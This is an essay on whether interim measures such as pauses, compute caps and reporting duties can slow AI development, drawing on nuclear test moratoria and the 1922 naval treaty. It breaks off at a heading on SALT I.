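# Which Interim Measures Slow AI Development: Lessons from Arms Control

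## What an interim measure is, and how to tell whether it slows anything

An interim measure is a partial restraint on a technology, usually a temporary one, that governments or companies adopt before a comprehensive agreement exists or because they cannot reach one. Examples include a halt to nuclear test explosions while diplomats work on a treaty, a five-year limit on missile launchers, a duty to report large AI training runs, and a pause in which a company trains no new model. Most of the experience with such measures comes from arms control, which Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), starts from the same definition and models a pause between two countries racing to build AI.

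Partial measures are popular because they require less of the parties than a full settlement does, and sometimes they require nothing. A government can sign a limit it never meant to exceed, or stop one line of work and move the staff to another. Every party can therefore comply while development continues as fast as it would have without the measure.

Calls to slow AI come mainly from people who think it is advancing faster than the means of controlling it. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that AI control needs more time, and that more chips, energy or capital would not help. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, write that safety measures keep failing and that most developers would rather catch up on safety before accelerating further. Many members of the public have more everyday reasons, such as jobs and electricity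 use. In an AP-NORC poll cited by josefely (2026) in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 64% of Americans called AI development too fast and 8% too slow. Opponents answer that delay would also hurt people. IFP, a think tank on innovation policy, says a slowdown could postpone economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases, although it would accept one if automated AI research proved dangerous. The other main objection is that a country that slows alone may lose the lead to one that does not. When several company leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, Beijing dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and President Trump showed no interest. The essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* replies that the effect of safety work on the race is too small to matter. That reply is a problem for anyone who wants delay, because a rule that barely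 slows a country's AI development also provides little extra time to work on control.

### Kinds of interim measure

| Kind | What the restrained party must do | When it slows development |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report its activities, stocks or accidents | When someone reads the report and acts on it |
| Numerical ceiling | Stay under a number of ships, launchers, chips or operations | When the number is lower than the party had planned |
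| Freeze | Stop a named activity where it stands | When further progress depends on that activity |
| Waiting period | Let a set time pass between one step and the next | When the next round of work has to wait as well |
| Denial of supplies | Nothing; someone else withholds materials or parts | When the party can neither make them nor buy them elsewhere |

Disclosure is the mildest of these and usually the easiest to get. China has spent several years building a system of compulsory registration and testing for AI models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that it did so without dramatically slowing innovation. A ceiling, which looks stronger than disclosure, has an effect only when it is a binding limit, meaning one that stops the restrained party from doing something it would otherwise have done. A cap of twenty ships doesn't restrain a navy that planned to build only fifteen. Denying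 supplies doesn't require the restrained party's consent, but a party that hasn't consented has a strong reason to get around the restriction.

Proposals for AI often combine several kinds. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out four ways for the American government to "pace" AI, meaning to deliberately delay the arrival of AI of a given capability. The first is a freeze on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only in-house. The second requires companies to devote at least, say, 70% of their computing to outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. The third makes companies wait about nine months after a model finishes training before they use it for AI research. The fourth caps risk directly, for example at a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company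 per month.

These options would require inspectors to check quite different things. Auditors can count chip-hours, though there would be some dispute over which hours went to safety. Nobody can measure existential risk directly, so a cap on it depends on the assessors' judgement.

### The inputs to AI progress

Whether a restraint slows AI depends on what it restrains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three inputs to AI development. Compute is the computation used to train and run models, measured in operations (FLOP) or chip-hours. Algorithms determine how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Data is the text, images and other material models train on. For the most compute-intensive models, training compute has grown about fivefold a year. Better algorithms have improved efficiency two- to sixfold a year, and training datasets have grown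 about 2.5-fold a year.

Researchers need compute to test ideas for better algorithms. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains researchers have found, and that finding those gains takes both labour and experiments. In her simple model, labour and experiment compute matter equally, so doubling the rate of discovery through labour alone takes four times the labour.

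Much of that labour now comes from AI. The evaluation group METR spent months inside Anthropic, a leading AI company, and on Cotra's reading of its report, capabilities there advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the gain that persists. When AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, the process is called recursive self-improvement. An interim measure that limits hiring, training runs or chip purchases may not affect this source of progress.

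Suppose a treaty froze the compute in the largest training runs at today's level and did nothing else. Before the freeze, compute multiplied what developers could achieve by five each year and algorithms multiplied it by two to six, for a combined factor of 10 to 30. Under the freeze, only the factor of two to six from algorithms remains. Because this growth compounds, we compare the logarithms of the factors, which shows that about 30% to 53% of the old pace survives. The true share could be higher, because developers could use the chips freed from giant training runs for experiments that improve algorithms faster than before. It could be lower if the freeze also covered experiments, since algorithms would then improve more slowly.

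Restraints most often lose their force through substitution, which means moving effort from a restrained activity to an unrestrained one that serves the same end. How much substitution is possible depends on what economists call complementarity. If two inputs are strong complements, a shortage of one limits output however much there is of the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data, and compute for experiments, for training and for running models as possible bottlenecks. A restraint slows development as a whole if it limits a bottleneck, but mostly shifts work elsewhere if the restrained input has ready substitutes.

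The evidence so far suggests that developers have a fair amount of room to rearrange their work. The Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese researchers were highly inventive even though American export controls left them with far less computing power. Developers everywhere have also begun to put a larger share of their compute into running models, which give better answers when they compute for longer, and a smaller share into initial training. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that this shift may profoundly affect AI governance. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) examines the problem it poses for a proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 operations.

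Even a restraint on the right input may need to be severe. In a second model, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so a regulator who wants to halve the speed must take away three quarters of the compute. In the paper's scenario, going from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed. Cutting the share of compute that goes to capability research from 50% to 7.7%, a reduction of about 85%, delays this by one year, to 30 months.

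### Time bought

The measure of success in the chapters that follow is time bought: how much later a capability arrives because of the measure, after subtracting any catching up once the measure ends. Say that progress normally runs at a rate *g*, and that under the measure, for a period *T*, it runs at a lower rate *g′*. Over the period developers fall short of where they would have been by (*g* − *g′*)*T*. At their normal rate they would need (*g* − *g′*)*T*/*g* to cover that distance, and this is the delay. If *R* stands for the time they later recover by going faster than normal, then

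time bought = *T*(1 − *g′*/*g*) − *R*

If a measure halves the rate of progress for 12 months, *g′*/*g* is one half and the delay is 6 months. If developers then recover 4 months by running all at once the experiments they designed during that year, the remaining delay is 2 months. By the same calculation, the imaginary freeze on training compute, held for 12 months, causes a delay of 5.7 to 8.4 months before any recovery.

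The term *R* is the rebound, meaning faster progress after a measure ends because people stored up work, parts or ideas while it was in force. It can be large. In Gan's scenario, available compute doubles every six months whether or not anybody is using it for research. A 12-month pause at the start delays the next milestone by 12 months, but by his formula it delays the final milestone by only about 5 months, because the company resumes work with four times the compute it had when it stopped. Both figures are correct, so an estimate of the delay should name the milestone it refers to.

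Pausing one company for a year may not delay AI development as a whole, because the world gets a capability when the first developer reaches it. *Agreements Have a Clock* considers a leading country six months ahead of a rival. If the leader halts, the rival needs about 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because at first it gets 81% of its progress from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. A solo pause longer than that gives up the lead. Lifland and colleagues make a related argument for national rules, that American restraint would also slow China, whose companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. The six-month and 12-month figures are judgements that Gan borrowed from the same group, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not reliable forecasts.

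### The pace against which to judge a delay

A two-month delay means little in shipbuilding but matters more in AI, and METR's measurements give an idea of how much. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then works out the task length at which an AI model succeeds 50% of the time. It calls this the model's time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

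At that rate the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so a six-month delay reduces it by a factor of roughly three. The two months of delay left over in the worked example reduce it by a factor of about one and a half, so on any given day the best model would handle tasks about two thirds as long as it otherwise would have.

The estimated doubling time looks fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both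 are tenfold increases. A month of delay may therefore hold back a larger increase in the difficulty of tasks AI can do at some stages than at others.

The sharpest dissent comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 and 41 times what the two companies observed, and OpenAI's internal figure was growing much more slowly. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore best read as the pace of progress on well-defined software tasks. It is still the most careful measure available, and it provides a common unit for comparing delays.

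### Knowing what would have happened otherwise

An observer can measure *g′*, at least roughly, by watching what developers do under the measure, but can't observe *g*, the pace at which they would have gone without it. The obvious substitute for *g* is the trend before the measure began, but in AI that trend has been speeding up. In January METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole period of its data and about 131 days since 2023. The November figure is about 110 days.

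The bend in the trend can hide the effect of a successful measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding on Anthropic as a doubling of pace, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. If a rule had held the company to its old pace for a year, an observer comparing its progress with the old trend would have seen no change and called the rule useless, even though it had delayed progress by 6 months. Across the uncertainty range, the delay would be between just under 3 months and 8 months. Outsiders cannot easily narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the assessors found most informative.

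Some kinds of evidence are better than a trend line, and the best is a record of a decision, such as a navy scrapping a ship it had ordered or a company postponing a training run it had scheduled. Such records show that a limit was binding. A comparison with a similar party outside the measure also helps if the two were on similar paths beforehand, but rivals seldom are. A rush of activity just before a measure starts, or just after it ends, suggests that the measure held the parties back, though the rush also reduces the delay the measure achieves. Proof of compliance is much weaker evidence than it looks, because a party can easily comply with a rule that doesn't restrict anything it planned to do. A slowdown may also have a different cause, such as a lack of money or a failed design.

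### Benefits other than delay

A measure that does not delay AI development may still be worth having because it can give warning. A 1989 American government assessment of START, the treaty that cut Soviet and American strategic nuclear arms, divided verification into three tasks: gathering information, judging whether a breach matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. Reporting duties help with the gathering, but the value of the information depends on how much time is left to respond. Gan works out a case in which two countries pause while their stocks of compute keep growing. At the start, a country that cheats needs 12 months to catch up with the leader; after a year of the pause it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. An inspectorate that takes ten months to find cheating is therefore quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

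A measure can also slow development while making it less safe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the compute rule that stretches 18 months to 30 raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because the world then spends longer with each dangerous model. The value of a delay therefore depends on what people do with the extra time.

The remaining benefits take longer to appear and are harder to measure. According to Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, verification lets countries pursue shared commitments with more confidence that the others are keeping theirs. Officials who have admitted foreign inspectors once also know how to do it again. In 1988, Soviet and American scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. The experiment delayed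 no weapons on either side, but *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits it with making later arms control agreements easier to reach.

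## Nuclear test moratoria and partial test bans, 1958 to today

The 1988 experiment came thirty years into an effort to stop nuclear test explosions. Historians can follow that effort unusually closely because every explosion has a date and a country. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, at least eight countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, the overwhelming majority to develop weapons or study their effects. Before computers could simulate an explosion well, testing was the only sure way to learn whether a new warhead worked, so stopping tests looked like a way to stop development.

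### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Public fear of radioactive fallout led to the first halt in testing. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to fallout, and one of them died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the pressure grew until March 1958, when the Soviet Union announced that it would unilaterally stop testing. The Australian prime minister Menzies recalled in his *Statement by the Prime Minister* that Western governments replied that such declarations were worthless without inspection.

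Scientists from both sides then met in Geneva to work out how inspection might work. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons (one kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The halt began on 31 October 1958, but nobody had built any of the posts or written a treaty, so the West was relying on the kind of declaration it had called valueless. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but he did not resume it.

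The halt constrained weapons development, at least on the American side. The Livermore laboratory wanted to develop small battlefield weapons, and its director, Edward Teller, opposed the halt. The physicist Hans Bethe, who advised Eisenhower, thought the loss unimportant because the United States already had weapons of "every type in every yield". A panel he chaired had found that a ban would leave the Americans ahead in nearly all weight classes, though their smaller and lighter weapons could still be improved.

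Design work continued during the halt. Los Alamos ran a few dozen "hydronuclear" experiments, in which the nuclear part of the explosion released less energy than a pound of TNT. Soviet designers kept working too, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later recalled that Khrushchev told the weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that tests would resume that autumn. The series began less than eight weeks later, on 1 September, and included tests of about 30 and 50 megatons in October. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* counts 58 Soviet explosions in the atmosphere in the last four months of 1961. No laboratory could have designed that many devices in eight weeks. President Kennedy complained that the Soviets had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", as quoted by the history blog Realtime1960s. The United States was less ready, so it began with small underground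 explosions on 15 September and did not test in the atmosphere again until the following spring.

According to Simon Cleobury, writing for the Singapore research school RSIS, the general weakness of a testing moratorium is that a country can secretly prepare to break it, even though everyone would notice the test itself. Pauses by AI companies have the same weakness.

The three countries rushed to test both before and after the moratorium. They exploded 116 devices in 1958, compared with 55 in 1957, including some in the last weeks before the deadline. From 1958 to 1962, including the halt, the United States averaged 37 tests a year and the Soviet Union 34, up from 32 and 16 in 1957. Testing was growing quickly before the halt, so the totals might have been even higher without it, but the moratorium mostly moved tests to other dates. It can have delayed a design by at most 34 months, if the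 design was ready in November 1958 and had to wait until September 1961. The rushes made up some of this delay, and perhaps nearly all of it for the Soviet Union.

Negotiators had meant to replace the halt with a treaty verified by inspections. One obstacle arose in January 1959, when Eisenhower's science advisers announced that, according to new data, far more earthquakes resembled small underground tests than the Geneva experts had assumed, so a ban would need more inspections. The Air Force analysts behind the new figures had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes "by a significant factor", Burr and Montford write, but the work was so secret that no one found the error for several years. The two sides still came close to a deal by the spring of 1960, with only the number of inspections and the length of a halt on small underground tests left to settle. Then the Soviet Union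 shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit that might have settled these issues collapsed.

### The treaty of 1963

Inspection remained the main obstacle to a test ban under Kennedy. American negotiators had begun by asking for about twenty inspections a year, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three, and later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The negotiators avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests, the only kind anybody thought required inspectors. On 5 August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

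Substitution was part of the bargain from the start. The American military chiefs, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate, supported it only after the White House met their conditions on further testing. The table, calculated from Fedchenko's counts, shows the result. It omits 1963, 1974 and 1992 because the rules changed during those years.

| Average explosions per year | United States | Soviet Union / Russia | Britain | France | China | Share not underground |
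|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–58, before the moratorium | 36.3 | 16.3 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 91% |
| 1959–60, moratorium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 1961–62, testing resumed | 53.0 | 69.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 71% |
| 1964–73, after the 1963 treaty | 38.9 | 17.4 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 8% |
| 1975–84, after the 1974 treaty | 18.0 | 24.2 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 1.6 | 1% |
| 1985–91 | 12.3 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 0% |
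| 1993–96, American moratorium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0% |

Fallout fell sharply. Radioactive carbon in the northern hemisphere's air peaked at nearly twice its natural level around 1963 and has declined ever since. Some fallout continued because France and China, which had refused to sign the treaty, exploded another 69 devices in the atmosphere, and some underground explosions vented through the soil. The health benefit was still large. A 2001 American government study that Burr and Montford cite tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

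Weapons development continued under the treaty. In the ten years after it, both superpowers tested slightly more often than they had before the moratorium. About two thirds of all American nuclear explosions, and slightly more than two thirds of all Soviet ones, took place in 1964 or later, all of them underground. These tests produced the compact warheads that allow a single missile to strike several targets. The treaty did prevent some work, such as testing very large bombs at full power and studying explosions at high altitude.

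The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed only underground tests, may also have held the Soviet Union back for a while. Soviet engineers had set off only two underground explosions before 1963, while the Americans had set off 89. The Soviet Union tested no weapons in 1963, 9 in 1964 and 14 in 1965, and did not pass its old average of 16 a year until 1966. The shortfall was about 26 tests, or a year and a half of testing at the old rate. This is an upper limit on the delay, since the designers probably had plenty of results to study after 138 explosions in sixteen months.

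### The 150-kiloton limit and the cheating that seismology invented

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty had little effect on the number of tests. Soviet tests became more frequent over the next decade. American tests became rarer, but they had already dropped from 39 in 1970 to 24 in 1971, so the treaty can't explain the fall. The limit did stop some large explosions, but the United States hurried through several tests of more than 200 kilotons in the months before it took effect in March 1976. Afterward, designers could test a large weapon at reduced power and calculate how it would perform at full power.

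The treaty is more instructive as a case of trying to enforce a number that one side can't measure directly. Each country estimated the other's yields from the shaking of the ground. Seismologists use a formula of the form

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

where *m* is the magnitude of the seismic waves, *Y* is the yield in kilotons and *b* is roughly 0.75. The constant *a* depends on the site. American seismologists knew it for Nevada, where they knew the yields. But Nevada sits on hot rock that absorbs much of the wave energy, whereas the main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits it well. The same bomb produced a larger signal in Kazakhstan.

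If an analyst ignored a difference of 0.3 of a magnitude, with *b* at 0.75, the estimated yield would be too high by a factor of 10^0.4, or about two and a half. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would look like one of 375. Many seismologists argued for a correction. Officials who distrusted the Soviet Union tended to prefer the higher figures, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Krepon, in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, describes the treaty as stuck in the Senate amid arguments over cheating.

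Correcting the bias would still have left random error. North Korea's test of September 2017 shows how large this error can be when outsiders have no calibrated explosions for comparison. The published magnitudes that Fedchenko collected ranged from 5.7 to 6.3, and the yield estimates from 50 kilotons to a megaton, a factor of twenty. With *b* at 0.75, the spread in magnitudes accounts for a factor of about six; the rest came from different ways of converting magnitude into yield. If a country tests just below a limit, errors even a tenth as large will make some of its tests look illegal. An AI compute threshold has the same problem if inspectors have to estimate the compute from outside.

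The United States and the Soviet Union settled their dispute over test yields by measuring explosions from close up. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American engineers lowered a cable into a hole beside a Soviet bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the engineers calculated the yield from how fast it shortened, without needing to know about the rock far below. American seismologists had also recorded the explosion from a distance, so they could work out *a*, the site-dependent constant in the formula relating seismic magnitude to yield, for Semipalatinsk. The corrected estimates were consistent with Soviet compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

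In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union added a protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty allowing on-site measurement of any test planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force on 11 December, sixteen years after it was signed. The Soviet Union had conducted its last test seven weeks earlier.

### Why the halt of 1992 lasted

The moratorium that began in 1992 was hardly more formal than Eisenhower's. The Soviet Union had stopped testing and declared a moratorium in 1991. The United States conducted its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992, and Congress then imposed a nine-month halt. The law allowed up to fifteen further tests and banned any after September 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the halt and conducted none of the fifteen tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, completed in 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions but has never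 entered into force, so the halt remains voluntary. It has lasted 34 years, compared with 34 months for Eisenhower's moratorium.

One explanation for why the later halt lasted is that the United States already had the designs it needed, after 1,030 tests, half of the world's total. But Bethe had made much the same argument in 1958, and it persuaded neither the laboratories nor the Pentagon. Demand for tests was much weaker the second time. Testing was at a record high and rising in 1958, while by 1991 the Cold War was over and the United States conducted seven tests, down from eighteen in 1984.

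Another explanation is that simulation replaced testing. American laboratories now maintain old warheads with supercomputers, powerful lasers and "subcritical" experiments, in which the plutonium never sustains a chain reaction. Jill Hruby, a former head of the American nuclear weapons agency, thinks even very small nuclear tests would add information but are not needed to maintain the stockpile, according to the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA). The substitution was useful because it met the strongest demand for tests, which was assurance that existing weapons still worked, without letting designers prove radically new ones. But the main programmes developed after 1992, so they better explain why the halt lasted than why it began.

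The role of reciprocity is harder to judge, but restraint by the main rival seems to have been what mattered. When Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987 with 23 explosions that year. The halts of 1991 and 1992 held because both superpowers joined. France and China kept testing until 1996, India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea began testing in 2006, but neither the United States nor Russia resumed testing in response.

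Self-interest also helped sustain the halt in testing. For *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*, Losey (2025) interviewed experts who agreed that if the United States resumed full testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. A halt preserves the lead of the country with the most test data and, if those experts are right, restrains countries with less. China stopped after 45 tests, and its designers have had to develop newer warheads without openly exploding any. That is the best reason to think the present halt slows weapons development, although nobody outside China can say by how many years. However, a test ban doesn't limit production, and China is greatly enlarging its arsenal.

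Cleobury argues that a government risks more by breaking a moratorium the longer it has lasted, because other countries come to treat restraint as the norm. According to the Arms Control Association, American support for what became the 1996 test ban treaty helped to secure the indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. A government that resumed testing would therefore put more at risk than it would have in 1961.

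### Was the 1963 treaty only an environmental measure?

Burr and Montford praise the 1963 treaty for its public health benefits but argue that it made superpower arms development easier by making underground tests routine. The test counts support their argument. The treaty may even have delayed a full ban by removing the fallout that had made so many people care about testing.

Defenders reply that a partial agreement was the only one available, and that it led to the later ones. The treaty's preamble commits the parties to seek an end to all test explosions, and the treaty showed that Washington and Moscow could sign and keep a nuclear agreement. But a full ban took another 33 years, and its more immediate causes were the end of the Cold War and the testing halts of 1991 and 1992. Improved monitoring is a more convincing link between the treaty and the later ban. It was another of the American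 military's conditions for accepting the treaty, and decades of listening to underground tests taught seismologists how to detect them. By 2003 monitors could detect explosions above one kiloton in any environment with high probability, which removed much of the old objection to a comprehensive ban. The treaty therefore gained very little time in the 1960s, but it probably made a stronger measure somewhat easier to reach later.

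### Threats to resume, 2025 and 2026

The testing halt is now under more strain than at any time since 1992. Russia withdrew its ratification of the 1996 treaty in 2023. On 30 October 2025 President Trump, citing other countries' testing programmes, wrote that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the tests as "noncritical explosions", which produce no nuclear blast (Fortune, 2025). President Putin promised "reciprocal measures" if others tested.

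In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that American officials also believed China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. Their evidence for the 2020 explosion is a seismic signal of magnitude 2.75, recorded by a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site, according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (OPB, 2026). An explosion packed tightly in rock would produce a signal that small with a yield of only a few tons or a few tens of tons. The officials say that China muffled a larger explosion by "decoupling", setting it off in a big cavity so that less energy reached the rock. Teller raised the same possibility in 1958 as an argument against the first moratorium.

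China calls the accusation unfounded. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the seismic data as inconclusive. Compliance with a ban set at zero is therefore harder to measure than compliance with the 150-kiloton limit, because at very low yields monitors may be unable to tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one or a small earthquake. The treaty provides for short-notice inspections to settle such cases, but only after it enters into force. It has 188 signatures but still needs ratification by nine countries, including the United States and China.

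The American position has meanwhile hardened. In August 2026 a State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, argued that the suspected Chinese tests justify preparations to resume explosive testing, as Salem (2026) reports in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*. Russia's foreign ministry replied in September that American statements about starting such preparations threatened the moratorium, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). On 30 September the United States set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada to learn how to detect decoupled tests, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026). A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the Trump administration was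 pushing to exchange visits to nuclear sites with China. If those visits included Lop Nur and Nevada, they could yield the kind of close-up evidence that ended the dispute over Semipalatinsk.

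## Ceilings on warships and missile launchers: 1922 and 1972

Besides restricting activities, as test bans do, governments have tried to limit how many weapons each side may own, which requires deciding what to count. In 1922 the largest naval powers capped their battleship tonnage, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers. The parties largely kept to both limits, but only the battleship cap clearly stopped weapons that a party was about to build.

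### The battleship halt

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning new battle fleets that they could barely afford. They met with France and Italy in Washington in November 1921, and on 6 February 1922 the five governments signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It dealt mainly with "capital ships", meaning battleships and battlecruisers. In practice the term covered any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. The table gives the main terms, from the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924).

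| | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, total tons | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers, total tons | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Old capital ships to scrap at once | 15 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfinished or planned capital ships to give up | 13 | 4 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruisers, total tons | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

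The capital ship tonnages were in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The parties also agreed, with a few exceptions, not to start building capital ships for ten years from 12 November 1921.

Japan accepted the smaller share partly because the treaty restrained the United States, which could outbuild it. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that mutual limits would shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The Americans and British also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands.

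The hardest bargaining was over ships that were finished or nearly finished. Japan wanted to keep its newest battleship, the *Mutsu*. In return, the United States completed two ships that were already more than 90% built, and Britain, which had none under construction, was allowed to build two new ones (Naval Gazing, 2018).

The treaty had no inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it laid a new ship's keel and how much the ship would displace. A battleship took years to build in a large shipyard, so hiding one would have been very difficult. Understating a ship's weight was easier, and several Japanese cruisers exceeded their limit by roughly 10%.

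The halt stopped real construction. The 31 unfinished or planned ships are much better evidence of this than the 45 old ships on the scrapping lists, many of which were obsolete and would soon have been retired anyway. One of the unfinished ships, the American battleship *Washington*, was about three quarters complete when the navy sank it as a target in 1924. Apart from Britain's two permitted ships, none of the three largest navies laid down a battleship between 1922 and the end of 1936. Britain then laid down two on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired.

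The 1922 treaty probably delayed American battleships of about 43,000 tons by at least a decade. The United States was building ships of that size in 1921 for completion in the mid-1920s, but it didn't complete one that large until the *Iowa* in 1943. Some of the delay would have happened without a treaty, because Congress was reluctant to pay for warships and left the navy below its treaty limits for years. But even if a lack of money had doubled the building time, the ships would have been finished in the early 1930s.

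### Cruisers, carriers and the end of the naval limits

Competition moved to cruisers almost immediately. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it didn't limit how many a navy could build. Most wartime cruisers had been around half that size. The maximum became the standard design, and navies gave up armour to carry the largest guns and reach high speeds within the weight limit. Two early French examples were virtually unprotected, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a cruiser limit because the Americans wanted large cruisers and the British wanted many small ones. In 1929 Congress authorised fifteen more large cruisers.

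In London in 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan tried to limit the smaller warships that the 1922 treaty had left uncapped. They agreed to have no more than 18, 15 and 12 heavy cruisers respectively, and set tonnage ceilings for light cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy rejected these additional limits. The London treaty also extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

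The new rules defined a light cruiser by its guns, which could be no larger than 6.1 inches. Japan responded with the *Mogami* class, which carried fifteen such guns on a hull big enough for heavier ones. After the limits ended, Japan converted the four ships to heavy cruisers by replacing the fifteen guns on each with ten 8-inch guns. The United States also built cruisers with fifteen guns just under the limit.

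Still, heavy cruisers and converted aircraft carriers could replace less than half of the tonnage the Americans gave up. The thirteen capital ships they gave up would have displaced about 550,000 tons. The 1930 treaty allowed them 180,000 tons of heavy cruisers, and the two unfinished battlecruisers they converted into carriers added 66,000 tons. A cruiser was also unlikely to survive a fight with a battleship.

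The conversions to carriers raise a more serious objection to the treaty. Its carrier ceilings were well above what any navy had in 1922, and a special clause let each country convert two hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States and Japan both did so. Japan's two, the *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The treaty slowed the building of battleships, which were about to lose their importance, and may have sped up the development of the carriers that replaced them.

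Many Japanese naval officers had never accepted a fleet three fifths the size of the American one, and the compromises of 1930 angered them further. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the Washington limits ended on 31 December 1936. The *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, is a clear case of rebound. Japanese designers began work on it while the limits still applied. Japan laid the keel in November 1937 and had the ship in service four years later.

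### SALT I and what satellites could count

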